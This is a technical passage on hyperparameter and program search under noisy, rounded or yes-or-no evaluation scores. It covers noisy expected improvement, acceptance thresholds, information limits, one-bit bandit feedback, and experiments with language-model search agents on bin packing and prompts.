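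### Noisy expected improvement and the knowledge gradient

Using the best prediction as the target is the simplest fix, and it takes almost no computation if the search considers only configurations it has already tried. However, it treats that prediction as certain. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, found that this often made the search cluster its trials in one place and explore too little. *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations* (2023) keeps the configuration with the best prediction as the incumbent but treats its true performance as unknown, and still derives an exact formula.

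Noisy expected improvement, the method that Letham and colleagues developed, also allows for uncertainty about which configuration is the best so far. It works as follows:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the noisy scores.
2. Draw a plausible set of true performances for all the configurations already tried.
3. Treat those values as exact, take the best of them as the target, and calculate the expected improvement of each new configuration.
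4. Repeat with more draws, average the results, and try the configuration with the highest average.

A configuration with one lucky score is the best in only some of the draws, so it no longer sets the target by itself. Spreading the draws evenly keeps computation low because fewer are needed. In one test, 16 evenly spread draws located the best next trial as accurately as 50 random ones. The method never repeats a configuration but tries many close to the apparent optimum, so it works equally well if the evaluator returns stored scores for repeated configurations.

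Noisy expected improvement corrects the target but still values the next trial as if its score would be exact. The knowledge gradient takes that noise into account as well. It values a trial by how much it is expected to raise the best prediction anywhere:

KG(*x*) = E[highest prediction after a trial at *x*] − highest prediction now

A noisy trial changes predictions less, so it is less useful. The standard deviation of the change at the configuration tried is σ²/√(σ² + *v*²), the same expression that limits random search's gain. If σ is 0.5 points, the change has a standard deviation of 0.43 points when the noise *v* is 0.3 points and 0.30 points when *v* is 0.67 points. A trial that doesn't beat the incumbent can still be useful, for instance by showing that the incumbent's score was lucky or that a neighbouring region is better than it looked.

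*The Parallel Knowledge Gradient Method for Batch Bayesian Optimization* (Wu and Frazier, 2016) showed that this rule reduces to expected improvement when scores are exact and the search must return a configuration it has tried. The rule takes a lot of computation, because the search has to find the highest prediction again for every possible outcome of every possible trial. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) notes that implementations generally have to approximate the rule.

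With either rule, the search should finish by returning the configuration with the best predicted score, because the best observed score may be partly due to lucky noise.

### Experiments with added noise

Letham and colleagues compared noisy expected improvement with three alternatives on four test problems, with 50 evaluations per run and 100 runs per problem. Noisy expected improvement did best or tied for best on all four. One alternative differed only in using the best prediction as the target, so the difference in their results came entirely from how they handled noise. But the problems also had noisy constraints, and this alternative tended to cluster its trials where its predictions left it unclear whether a configuration met them. A search that only maximizes accuracy may therefore gain less from using noisy expected improvement. All the methods were given the true size of the noise.

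An evaluator can safely publish the size of the added noise, because the guarantees from differential privacy hold even if the search knows it. Otherwise, the search has to estimate it. Wu and Frazier tested the knowledge gradient on four functions with added noise of 0.5, which the search had to estimate, and its lead over other rules was larger than with exact scores. They also tuned a classifier of handwritten digits using 1,000 randomly chosen test images instead of all 10,000. The final error over 20 runs was close to that with the full set.

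*Bayesian Optimization for Intrinsically Noisy Response Surfaces* (2025) varied the noise and the design of the search together. More noise led to worse final results, and noise did the least harm when it was smallest near the optimum. Starting with more configurations helped, but repeating the initial ones made little difference. This fits how a Gaussian process pools neighbouring scores, and it suggests using extra training runs to try new configurations.

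*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a study of laboratories that choose their own experiments, added normally distributed noise to simulated searches. Reducing the noise mattered more when the performance function was more complex. Neighbouring points on a complex function are less correlated, so fewer other scores help to correct the noise in each one.

A search can also become too confident in its model. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) tests a correction that gives each score less weight than the standard formula does. The tests cover 61 benchmark problems with noise of standard deviation 2, including noise that produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does. According to the paper, the results arise because the correction keeps the search from settling too early on a region that looks good locally.

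Most of these tests used artificial functions and arbitrary noise levels. *BoLT* (2026), a benchmark built from language-model tuning tasks, instead measured the noise by evaluating each of 30 to 100 configurations five times. On the benchmark's scales, the standard deviation was 0.029 for one hyperparameter task and 0.011 for choosing a mixture of training data. In the data-mixture task, the mathematics score was nearly three times as noisy as the coding score. In one version of that task, the mathematics noise varies with the configuration, whereas a standard Gaussian process assumes the same noise level everywhere.

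### Rounded scores in a Gaussian model

A Gaussian process models errors as normally distributed and independent between trials. Rounding errors have neither property, because they can't exceed half a rounding step and the same unrounded score always produces the same error.

If the rounding step *h* is no larger than the noise already in the scores, rounding can be treated as extra noise with a standard deviation of *h*/√12 per score. With a step of 0.3 points and existing noise of 0.3 points, total noise rises only to 0.31 points, which would mean about 8% more evaluations.

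Large steps in the score cause more trouble because many neighbouring configurations get the same score, which makes the region look flat, and then the score jumps by a full step. Fitting the kernel and noise level to such data may produce a model in which performance is flatter than it really is, or much rougher.

Repeated rounded scores can also make the model overconfident. Suppose the model predicts 72 ± 0.5 points for a configuration, and scores are rounded to the nearest point but have no other noise. Five queries all return 72. A Gaussian process that treats rounding as independent noise of 0.29 points narrows its prediction to 72 ± 0.125, which practically rules out a true value of 72.4. But any true value between 71.5 and 72.5 would have produced the same five scores. The correct uncertainty is about 0.27 points after the first score, and the other four add no information.

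The remedy is to replace the bell-curve error with a likelihood that matches how the evaluator produced the score. If noise of size *v* enters before rounding, the probability of seeing a rounded score *y* when the true value is *f* is:

P(*y* given *f*) = Φ((*y* + *h*/2 − *f*)/*v*) − Φ((*y* − *h*/2 − *f*)/*v*)

Without noise, the probability is 1 if *f* lies within half a step of *y* and 0 otherwise. *Perturbative Corrections for Approximate Inference in Gaussian Latent Variable Models* (2013) treats this case. The predictions no longer have an exact formula, so the paper approximates them with bell curves. *Piecewise Deterministic Sampling for Constrained Distributions* (2025) instead draws plausible functions consistent with the rounded values, in an example with only four possible answers. Noisy expected improvement could use such draws directly, since it already averages over plausible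 true values. Neither paper tested whether the better model speeds up a search.

With this likelihood, the jumps become useful. If one learning rate scores 72 and a slightly higher one scores 73, the performance function must cross 72.5 somewhere between them. Seed variation can also reveal differences smaller than a step. With seed noise of 0.3 points, a configuration with a true accuracy of 72.4% scores 73 in about 37% of training runs, compared with 5% for one at 72.0%. But if there is no noise before rounding and all the best configurations fall within the same step, the search can't use their scores to choose between them.

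## Rounded scores, acceptance thresholds and yes-or-no answers

Bayesian optimization can partly make up for a rounded score by modelling the rounding. A keep-if-better search has no such model, so it keeps a real improvement only if the rounded score changes. Rounding can therefore hide small improvements indefinitely. An acceptance threshold hides them too, but it can also make the search better by rejecting changes that look good only by chance.

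### Rounding with a small step

Rounding to the nearest multiple of *h* produces an error between −*h*/2 and *h*/2. If the scores are spread over many steps, every error in that range is about equally likely, and the variance is:

(1/*h*) · ∫ *x*² d*x* from −*h*/2 to *h*/2 = *h*²/12

The square root of this is the *h*/√12 error per score used earlier. A step of 0.1 points adds an error of about 0.03 points to each score and 0.04 to the difference between two. When the error in the difference is combined with a paired error of 0.14 points, the total is 0.146 points. Removing about 8% of the holdout examples would have the same effect, which is too small to matter in most searches.

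The formula becomes unreliable when the candidates differ by less than a rounding step. Their rounding errors are then almost the same, so their rounded scores usually tie. Querying the same models again gives the same tie, whereas noise drawn afresh for each query would average out.

### Gains of 0.1 points and a step of 0.5

Suppose an incumbent scores 71.27% on the holdout and the evaluator rounds to the nearest 0.5 points. Every score from 71.25 up to 71.75 appears as 71.5. The search now finds five changes, each of which adds 0.1 points:

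| Changes applied | Exact score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 71.27 | 71.5 |
| 1 | 71.37 | 71.5 |
| 2 | 71.47 | 71.5 |
| 3 | 71.57 | 71.5 |
| 4 | 71.67 | 71.5 |
| 5 | 71.77 | 72.0 |

A keep-if-better search accepts all five with exact scores, but with rounded scores it never gets past the second row. After the first change the rounded scores tie, so the search restores the old version. The next change therefore also starts from 71.27 and ends at 71.37, and the search rejects it and every later improvement of the same size.

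A different starting score would let the search accept at most one gain. If the incumbent's unrounded score is equally likely to be anywhere within a 0.5-point step, a gain of 0.1 points has a 20% chance of crossing into the next step. The new score is then less than 0.1 points above the boundary, so the next boundary is at least 0.4 points away and another 0.1-point gain can't reach it. On average, the search keeps 0.02 points out of ten available gains worth 1 point in total.

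Luck on the holdout barely changes this. With a paired error of 0.14 points, a change worth 0.1 points occasionally gains much more on the holdout. But starting from 71.27, it would have to gain 0.48, which happens about once in 300 attempts.

The search could instead accept ties, as the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm does, the standard keep-if-better algorithm in theoretical work. It would then keep all five changes above, but also any harmful change that leaves the score within the same step. Suppose every change either adds or removes 0.1 points. If both kinds are equally common, climbing from 71.27 to the next step takes 30 experiments on average, compared with 10 for exact scores. If only one change in ten is an improvement, it takes about 83,000 experiments, compared with 50, because harmful changes keep lowering the incumbent's score to the bottom of the step. Accepting ties is therefore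 a poor remedy for autoresearch, where failures far outnumber successes, unless most of the failures are harmless.

### Randomized rounding

Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2021), in *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication*, round values up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. With a step of 0.5 points, a score of 71.12 becomes 71.5 with probability 24% and 71.0 otherwise. Engineers call this dithering. Its variance is *h*²/6 on average, twice that of ordinary rounding, so the typical error is about 0.2 points. But a gain of 0.1 changes the distribution of the answers whatever the incumbent's score.

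For a keep-if-better search, an evaluator could go further and use the same random draw to round both models' scores, which shifts all the rounding boundaries by one random amount before each comparison. Two scores 0.1 points apart then round to different values in 20% of comparisons, and the worse score never rounds to a higher value than the better one. The search would need about five attempts to detect a gain of this size, whereas with fixed boundaries it might never detect it.

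However, repeated queries reveal the exact scores. If the challenger wins 20% of its comparisons with the same incumbent and ties the rest, it must be ahead by a fifth of a step. To hide the scores, an evaluator would again have to limit queries or store the answers.

### Choosing an acceptance threshold

A threshold applied to the exact difference treats every incumbent alike, wherever its score falls. If a change has a true gain of *g*, the paired error is *e* and the threshold is θ, then:

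P(accept) = Φ((*g* − θ)/*e*)

The table uses a paired error of 0.14 points, which corresponds to 2% disagreement on 10,000 examples.

| True effect of the change | No threshold | Threshold of 0.14 | Threshold of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowers accuracy by 0.1 | 24% | 4% | 0.3% |
| none | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| raises accuracy by 0.1 | 76% | 39% | 10% |
| raises accuracy by 0.5 | nearly 100% | 99% | 94% |

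A threshold of 0.28 points, or two paired errors, rejects nearly all useless changes and keeps nearly all large gains, but it also rejects nine out of ten gains of 0.1 points. Whether it helps depends on the mix of changes the search proposes.

Suppose 60 of 100 changes lower accuracy by 0.1 points, 30 do nothing, eight raise it by 0.1 and two raise it by 0.5. Without a threshold, the search accepts so many harmful changes that true accuracy rises by only 0.2 points. With a threshold of 0.14 or 0.28, it rises by about 1 point. If the two large gains were missing, the search without a threshold would lose about 0.8 points of true accuracy, even though its holdout score would rise with every change it accepted. With a threshold of 0.28, it would gain 0.06 points.

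So a threshold helps most when harmful changes are common and each one is small. If nearly every proposal were a real gain of 0.1 points, a threshold of 0.28 would lose most of the progress. The calculation ignores the incumbent's inflated holdout score, which will probably lower later acceptance rates.

Seed variation between training runs raises the threshold needed to reject useless changes. If each run adds 0.28 points of seed noise, the total error in the difference between two scores is 0.42 points, and a threshold of 0.28 accepts 25% of useless changes. Raising the threshold to 0.84 brings that back to 2%, but only about a fifth of the 0.5-point gains would then pass. At that noise level, repeating the training runs may be a better use of computation than raising the threshold.

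Beielstein, Ewald and Markon (2003), in *Optimal Elevator Group Control by Evolution Strategies*, set the threshold by a statistical test. They score the old and new candidates *n* times each, estimate the standard deviation *s* of the scores, and require a lead of:

θ = *t* · *s* · √(2/*n*)

Here *t* comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the tolerated chance of a false acceptance. That chance starts high, so the search explores freely, and shrinks during the run. The method tuned 36 weights of a neural network that assigns elevators to passengers, with each version judged by simulated waiting times. Over 80 runs, the versions found with a threshold could carry about 2,070 passengers an hour on average, compared with about 1,925 without one. The simulator drew new passengers for every evaluation, so rescoring a candidate gave a new result. On a fixed holdout, only retraining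 would provide the repeated scores that the formula needs.

Theory is less favourable to a hard cutoff. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (Qian, Yu and Zhou, 2013) examines how often noise can occur before a keep-if-better search becomes impractically slow. The search looks for a string of *n* ones, where the score counts the ones and noise sometimes scores a string with one bit flipped. A search that kept the incumbent's old score tolerated noise on almost every evaluation. Scoring the incumbent again at each comparison made the search tolerate far less noise, because an unlucky new score could make it discard a good incumbent. Adding a threshold of 2 restored the lost tolerance but gave no proven advantage over keeping the old score. A softer threshold, which accepts borderline gains with a small probability, made the search practical at any noise level.

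This result suggests that rejecting every borderline gain can be wasteful, but it doesn't show that hard thresholds fail in model training, because it comes from a toy problem in which noise can never change a score by more than 1. Qian and colleagues also proved that noise speeds up the search on a problem designed so that following the score leads away from the best string. A strict threshold would prevent the mistaken acceptances that can help a search leave a dead end.

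### Passing small gains in a bundle

Small gains can pass a threshold together even when none would pass alone. If the changes affect different examples, the combined gain grows in proportion to the number of changes, while the paired error grows only with the square root of that number.

If each change is worth 0.1 points and the threshold is two paired errors, a single change passes 10% of the time. A bundle of five gains 0.5 points and disagrees with the incumbent on about 10% of examples, so its paired error is 0.32 points and its threshold is 0.63. It passes 34% of the time, and a bundle of ten passes 59% of the time. If the threshold stays at 0.28, the value for a single change, the bundle of five passes 76% of the time, but a bundle of five useless changes also passes 19% of the time.

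Bundling also works against coarse rounding. Five gains of 0.1 points always move the score by a full 0.5-point step, wherever the incumbent started.

Choosing which changes to bundle is hard. If only one change in five raises accuracy, by 0.1 points, and the others each lower it by 0.1, a random bundle of five lowers accuracy by 0.3 on average. The search needs another way to judge each change, such as whether it lowers the loss on data the search can examine freely. It also has to continue from a version that the evaluator has not accepted. A loop that restores the old file after every "no", as autoresearch does, can never build a bundle one change at a time.

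### How much information an answer carries

If the agent in Karpathy's two-day run had received only "improved" or "not improved", its whole record would have been one of the possible ways to place 20 successes among 700 attempts. The information in that record is at most:

log₂(700 choose 20) ≈ 128 bits

That is 0.18 bits per experiment. An answer carries a full bit only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and here the answer was "no" 97% of the time. The proof for the one-bit ladder bounds overfitting by counting the same records, so giving the search little information protects the holdout but also limits how much the search can learn from it.

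The other kinds of feedback give more information. The table assumes a holdout of 10,000 examples and scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.58 points, as in the earlier example.

| Answer | Bits per answer |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 7.9 |
| Rounded to 0.1 points | 4.6 |
| Rounded to 0.5 points | 2.3 |
| Above or below the median candidate | 1 |
| Improved on the best so far, 20 times in 700 | 0.18 |

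However, most of the bits in an exact score describe noise. With a candidate spread of 0.5 points and noise of 0.3, an exact score carries only about 0.96 bits about the candidate's true performance:

½ · log₂(1 + *s*²/*v*²) = ½ · log₂(1 + 0.5²/0.3²) ≈ 0.96

Knowing whether a candidate beats the median gives about 0.47 bits of information about its true performance, so reducing a noisy score to this yes-or-no answer loses only half of the score's information. Asking every time whether a candidate has beaten the record loses more, because the answer is nearly always "no".

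### The limit on search by comparison

Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, turned this kind of counting into a limit on any search that uses only comparisons. After *n* comparisons there are at most 2^*n* possible sequences of answers, so the search can end in at most 2^*n* different places, apart from its own random choices. To locate the best combination of *d* settings to within a fraction ε of each setting's range, it must be able to reach about (1/ε)^*d* different places. It therefore needs at least about this many comparisons:

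*n* ≥ *d* · log₂(1/ε)

Choosing among 100 values for each of five settings takes at least 33 yes-or-no comparisons, each of which gives at most one bit of information. For 20 settings the minimum is 133 bits, slightly more than the whole record of Karpathy's run would have held. If every combination were equally likely to be the best, a search with 700 yes-or-no answers and no more than 20 successes would find the best one at most about one time in 40.

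A well-designed search can come close to the limit on easy problems. If the loss depends only on the distance from the optimum, comparing two points on either side of the middle of a range shows which half contains the optimum, so each comparison supplies a full bit. Teytaud and Gelly describe a keep-if-better method that works through the binary digits of each setting in a similar way. An agent that tries one promising edit after another learns less from each comparison, because the two outcomes are much less evenly likely. But it also knows which edits usually help and can read its own training logs, and the limit doesn't count either source of information.

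The limit is looser when the evaluator reports where each new candidate ranks among all the earlier ones. The 700th candidate could take any of 700 places, and a full ranking of 700 candidates contains about 5,600 bits. Teytaud and Gelly showed that full rankings can speed up convergence, though only on functions they built for the purpose. Eight training runs done in parallel provide only three bits in total if the evaluator reports just which candidate did best.

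Teytaud and Fournier tightened these limits in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension* and extended them to discrete choices, such as which component to include. *Lower Bounds for Evolution Strategies* notes that a search that uses only ranks converges more slowly but is more robust. For example, changing the scores without changing their order does not affect it.

Noise changes the comparison between scores and one-bit answers. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, considered bowl-shaped functions with fresh noise of size σ in every evaluation. They proved that after *T* evaluations of a function with *d* settings, no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times:

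√(*d*σ²/*T*)

Their own method uses only noisy yes-or-no comparisons, and its error is at most of order:

√(*d*³σ²/*T*)

Both shrink with the square root of *T*, so replacing noisy scores with noisy comparisons doesn't change the rate of progress. The error bound for comparisons is larger by a factor of *d*, but that could be a weakness of this method or its proof rather than an effect of one-bit answers.

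When two candidates differ by much less than the noise, the size of an observed difference adds little information beyond its sign. If the noise is normally distributed, the sign keeps 2/π of the information, or about 64%, so a search that uses only signs would need about 1.6 times as many comparisons as one that also uses sizes. When one gain is far larger than the noise, the sign alone doesn't show that this change is worth more than the others.

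*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) proves that even with exact scores, the number of evaluations a deterministic search needs in the worst case grows almost as fast as the square of the number of settings.

### One-bit feedback in bandit problems

In the bandit problems used to analyse successive halving, each pull of an arm gives a new random reward. Several groups have asked how much worse the player does if a sensor observes the reward and sends the player only one bit about it.

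When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hanna and colleagues round each one randomly, to 1 with a probability equal to the reward and to 0 otherwise. This keeps the average correct and preserves the usual bound on cumulative regret, as long as the rewards already vary over much of that range. If the range is much wider than the noise, the bound grows in proportion to the ratio of range to noise. In general, they found that keeping regret within a factor of 1.5 of the original takes at least 2.2 bits per reward under their conditions, and that 3.4 bits on average are enough.

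This penalty can be very large for holdout scores. Suppose an evaluator answers "yes" with probability 71.12% for a model that scores 71.12%. Each answer has a standard deviation of 45 points, so measuring a 0.1-point difference between two models to within 0.1 points would take about 400,000 answers per model. If everyone knows that the scores lie between 70% and 72%, the evaluator can instead raise the probability of "yes" from 0% at a score of 70% to 100% at a score of 72%, and about 200 answers per model are enough.

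Finding the best arm can cost a little more than keeping regret low. Luong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback*, proved that there are problems with *K* arms on which any one-bit method needs at least this many pulls, up to a constant:

(*K* − 1) · (σ²/Δ²) · log(σ/Δ) · log(1/δ)

Here Δ is the gap between the best arm and the rest, σ is the noise and δ is the accepted chance of error. The log(σ/Δ) factor disappears when full rewards are available. It is modest even without them, at 2.3 before constants when the gap is a tenth of the noise. The factor arises because the theorem allows occasional extreme rewards, which are hard to measure with one-bit questions. Accuracy always lies between 0 and 1, so the factor need not apply to it.

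Luong and colleagues also give a method that nearly matches the minimum. For each pull, it draws a random threshold and checks whether the reward exceeds it. It then estimates each arm's average from the yes-or-no answers. The method requires an advance estimate of each arm's average, accurate to within about σ.

Other results depend even more on who chooses the threshold. In Lau and Scarlett (2025), *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback*, the player looks for the arm with the highest median reward, or another chosen quantile. The player sets a new threshold for each pull and learns only whether the reward reached it, so the method works like a binary search with unreliable answers. One-bit feedback barely changes how the number of pulls grows, although the player needs on the order of log(range/precision) pulls even if the rewards never vary.

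Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints*, allow only one bit per batch of pulls. Over *T* pulls, batches of up to about √*T* can still give nearly the same regret as full feedback. But even without noise, identifying the best of *A* options can take log₂*A* bits. Ten yes-or-no questions could identify the best of 1,000 models, for example by asking each time whether the highest score is in a given half of the remaining models, but if the only question allowed is whether a model beats the record, all 1,000 have to be submitted.

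### Why a fixed holdout is different

The favourable bandit results rely on a new random reward for each query, which repeated queries to a fixed holdout don't produce. If scores are rounded to the nearest 0.5 points, models that score 71.02 and 71.12 will both appear as 71.0, no matter how many queries are made.

New examples would remove the tie. On each new set of 10,000 questions, the two scores would each move by about 0.45 points, often crossing a rounding boundary, so the better model's rounded scores would be higher when averaged over many sets. A company that evaluates models on each day's new users could therefore use the bandit results, but someone with a single holdout of 10,000 examples couldn't.

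Letting the search choose the thresholds would defeat the purpose of limiting it to yes-or-no answers. A score on 10,000 examples has 10,001 possible values, so a search that could test whether the score is above 71%, then adjust the threshold after each answer, would find the exact score in at most 14 tests. The method in Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020), *One-bit feedback is sufficient for upper confidence bound policies*, has a similar problem. It loses almost no performance over a long run because the sensor stores past rewards and sends their running average one binary digit at a time. An evaluator that did the same with holdout scores would gradually reveal them to the search.

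Adding fresh noise before each yes-or-no answer would make the answers more like those in the theory, but a search could then average repeated answers to recover the exact comparison. Without added noise, the answer always correctly identifies which model scores higher on the holdout, so a search can make fast progress towards the best holdout score, which may differ from the best true performance.

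The results of Jamieson and colleagues still partly apply to a keep-if-better search, because the search keeps proposing new changes, and each one alters the answers to a somewhat different set of questions. The sampling errors of successive comparisons therefore have some of the independence the theory requires. This lets the search combine many one-bit answers to learn, for example, that lower learning rates tend to help. It can't use them to settle a near-tie between two models, because repeating the same comparison gives no new evidence.

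## What research agents lose when their scores are noisy or reduced to one bit

After every experiment, a keep-if-better search chooses which version to keep and builds all its later work on that version. If the comparison is exact, the search always keeps the version with the higher holdout score. If the evaluator adds noise, or scores each version on a new sample of examples, the search sometimes keeps a worse version and discards a better one. How often this happens depends partly on what the search does with the old score of the version it has kept.

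### Re-scoring the incumbent or storing its score

Some optimizers score the incumbent again at every comparison. GEPA, which improves prompts for language models, tests the old and new prompts together on a fresh batch of examples. Others, such as FunSearch, which uses a language model to rewrite programs, score each candidate once and store the result in a database. Li (2026) compares the two approaches in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*.

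The incumbent's stored score tends to be too high, because a candidate is more likely to become the incumbent when noise raises its score. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the incumbent has a true accuracy of 71% but got a stored score of 73% by luck.

| Challenger's true accuracy | Accepted against the stored score | Accepted if the incumbent is re-scored |
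|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 24% |
| 71% | 2% | 50% |
| 72% | 16% | 76% |
| 74% | 84% | 98% |

The stored score acts as an unintended acceptance threshold of 2 points. It rejects nearly all harmful changes, but also most changes that would gain 1 point. Overestimates this large are common. In a simulation by Li where the noise was as large as the spread among candidates, the stored score exceeded the incumbent's true quality by 2.0 standard deviations of the noise after 32 evaluations and by 3.6 after 8,192.

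*Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) justifies re-scoring the incumbent on the grounds that a search can get stuck for a long time if the incumbent's score was too high by luck, because every new candidate looks worse. But re-scoring doubles the number of score queries per step, and one unlucky low score can remove a good incumbent.

On toy problems, a search often works better when it keeps its incumbent's old score instead of re-scoring it. Qian and colleagues found this when the score counted the ones in a string. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) tested a problem in which only the ones before the first zero count, with 128 runs for each setting. The search that re-scored its incumbent did far worse than the one that kept the old score.

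The choice matters only if a second query can return a different answer. On a fixed holdout with no added noise, the answer is always the same, so a lucky incumbent's score stays inflated either way. Hu and Tang found signs in their prompt-rewriting loops that this raises the threshold for challengers. With 16 holdout items, when the incumbent had itself won a comparison, the measured gains of accepted changes were 5.2 points too high on average. Their model predicted an overstatement of 9.7 points for a fresh set of items. An inflated incumbent score would produce this difference, because part of each challenger's luck only offsets the incumbent's.

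About 14% of the late candidates in those loops appeared to improve true accuracy, by up to 1.8 points, but almost none of them beat the incumbent. These gains were within measurement error, so some may not have been real. Drawing new holdout items for every round removes the inherited luck, but it did not raise the final gain in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, with three runs.

Searches that keep a population of candidates also reward luck. McAndrews (2026) used such a search in *Feedback Over Form* to design pipelines in which small language models write and repair code. Evaluating each pipeline only once inflated the results by 5 to 7% and selected lucky pipelines over good ones.

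### Where an evolution strategy stalls

An evolution strategy creates several candidates by adding random numbers to the current settings, then starts the next round from the best of them. *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) explains that noise can cause the strategy to misrank the candidates. One remedy is to score each candidate several times and average the results.

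A classical result from the work of Hans-Georg Beyer gives the point at which noise stops such a search. Suppose the loss is bowl-shaped with *d* settings, each score has fresh noise of size *v*, and the best of λ new candidates always replaces its parent. For large *d*, progress stops when the loss is above its minimum by about:

Remaining loss ≈ *d* · *v*/(4 · *m*(λ))

Here *m*(λ) is the expected maximum of λ draws from a standard bell curve, as in the formula for random search. With 20 settings, noise of 0.3 points and 10 candidates per round, the search stalls about 1 point from the best possible result. Near the optimum, the candidates differ so little that selection is hardly better than chance, and most random changes to the 20 settings lead away from the optimum.

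More rounds don't help, because the strategy discards its old scores. Bayesian optimization keeps them, so its error can continue to shrink. Scoring each candidate four times would halve the noise and the remaining loss. Doubling the number of candidates per round would reduce the loss only from 0.97 to 0.80 points. The formula assumes very small steps, and larger steps leave the search further from the optimum.

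### Noise as a temperature

Li derived a similar limit for keep-if-better searches that re-score the incumbent. With 1 point of noise in each score, such a search would accept a 0.2-point improvement 55.6% of the time and a 0.2-point loss 44.4% of the time, by the misranking formula used for successive halving. The ratio is 1.25, so selection favours the better version only slightly.

Now suppose the agent accepted every edit regardless of its score. After many edits, the quality of its programs would settle into some distribution, determined by the kinds of edits the agent makes. Selection shifts that distribution towards better programs. If each score has normally distributed noise of size σ, the share of time the search spends at quality *f* in the long run is proportional to:

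(share without selection) · e^(β*f*), where β = 2/(√π · σ) ≈ 1.128/σ

Physicists use the same formula for particles at a temperature of 1/β, so noise of size σ acts like a temperature of about 0.89σ. At low temperatures, particles stay near the lowest energy level, and they spread over more levels as the temperature rises.

If quality without selection follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the incumbent's long-run average quality is μ + β*s*². Suppose that without selection, accuracy would average 70% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The search settles at about 70.3% with noise of 1 point and about 70.6% with noise of 0.5 points, so halving the noise doubles the gain from selection. Once the search reaches this level, more experiments don't raise the incumbent's average quality, and a search that starts higher drifts down to it.

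When the noise comes from scoring both versions on a fresh batch of *m* examples, the formula becomes:

β ≈ 1.596 · √*m*/τ

Here τ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions' scores on one example. Because β grows with the square root of the batch size, doubling β takes four times as many examples.

The result is exact for only one noise distribution. For normally distributed noise, it is an approximation that improves as the edits get smaller. The result also assumes that, without selection, the agent moves from any version A to any version B as often as from B to A. Nobody knows whether edits by language models have this property.

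In simulations that met the assumptions, the long-run level matched the formula to within about 0.5% when the edits were small. The table compares the re-scored search with two alternatives that use the same number of score evaluations. Quality is measured in standard deviations of the quality of freshly drawn candidates, whose average is zero.

| Noise relative to the candidate spread | Evaluations | Random search | Keep-if-better, stored score | Keep-if-better, re-scored |
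|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 32 | 1.45 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| equal | 512 | 2.16 | 2.03 | 1.17 |
| equal | 32,768 | 2.92 | 4.26 | 1.13 |
| one third | 32 | 1.96 | 2.06 | 1.39 |
| one third | 512 | 2.88 | 6.01 | 3.63 |
| one third | 32,768 | 3.92 | 10.41 | 3.64 |

The search with stored scores kept improving because its rising threshold, though inflated, rejected more and more harmful changes. With heavy noise and few evaluations, random search beat both keep-if-better methods.

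### Li's tests on bin packing and prompts

Li then tested the formula on searches in which a language model rewrites programs. The main task was bin packing, in which a program places each item as it arrives, using as few bins as possible. A program's score on one problem was the theoretical minimum number of bins divided by the number it used, and its true quality was its average score over 200 problems. Every search started from a simple rule that scored 94.30%.

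Two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, proposed the changes. The instruction asked for a small edit, a complete rewrite, or just an improved or alternative version. Li first let each model make 100 changes in a row without selection, repeated this 24 times, and used the results to calculate where a search should settle. He recorded each prediction before running the search. Each search lasted 150 steps, and he ran six at each batch size (1, 4, 16 and 64 problems).

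Less noise led to better programs. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 64 reduced the noise in a comparison almost tenfold and raised the final quality by 0.28 to 0.41 points. Searches with the larger batches improved on the starting rule by 1.0 to 1.2 points, so the noisier searches lost between a quarter and somewhat over a third of that gain, depending on the model and instruction. Both kinds of search took the same number of steps, but the larger batches required 64 times as many test problems.

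The predicted levels were less accurate. The table shows how much of the predicted gain over unselected changes each search achieved, averaged over the batch sizes where the prediction was informative. The third column gives the correlation between a program's quality and that of its edited version when there was no selection.

| Model | Instruction | Correlation | Share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
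| Sonnet | rewrite | −0.01 | 119% |
| Haiku | rewrite | 0.13 | 109% |
| Haiku | improve or vary | 0.61 | 88% |
| Sonnet | improve or vary | 0.84 | 80% |
| Sonnet | small edit | 0.88 | 62% |
| Haiku | small edit | 0.91 | 73% |

Searches fell short of the prediction when new programs inherited most of their quality from the old ones, and exceeded it when they inherited little. Li noticed this pattern in the first four of these settings, then correctly predicted its direction in the other two. Results from a version of the test on the travelling-salesman problem varied too much between runs to be informative.

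The searches may have fallen short because they needed more time, but longer runs did not settle the question. Searches that made small edits to one very good program kept losing quality for 300 steps. With Haiku and batches of 4, they fell to 95.05%, below the predicted 95.31%. In another experiment, programs of equal quality ended at different levels depending on whether an earlier search had selected them, though the difference barely passed the planned test. A score that has stopped rising is therefore weak evidence that a search has reached its long-run level.

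Li's prediction also failed when Haiku rewrote a prompt for a letter-counting task. Each search compared prompts on batches drawn from 100 fixed questions. With batches of 4, Li predicted 47.4% accuracy for small edits and 67.4% for bolder ones, but the searches reached 75.6% and 78.1%. Small edits exceeded their prediction by more than bolder edits did, the opposite of the bin-packing pattern.

The unselected sequences for this test were only 60 steps long, and in the small-edit setting they drifted towards worse prompts. The best prompt in the sample behind that prediction scored 73%, so no weighting of the sample could have predicted 75.6%. Li suggests this as the cause but did not test it. Larger batches still led to higher scores in both settings. The temperature formula explains why noise limits a search, but evaluators can't yet use it to predict how good the final program will be.

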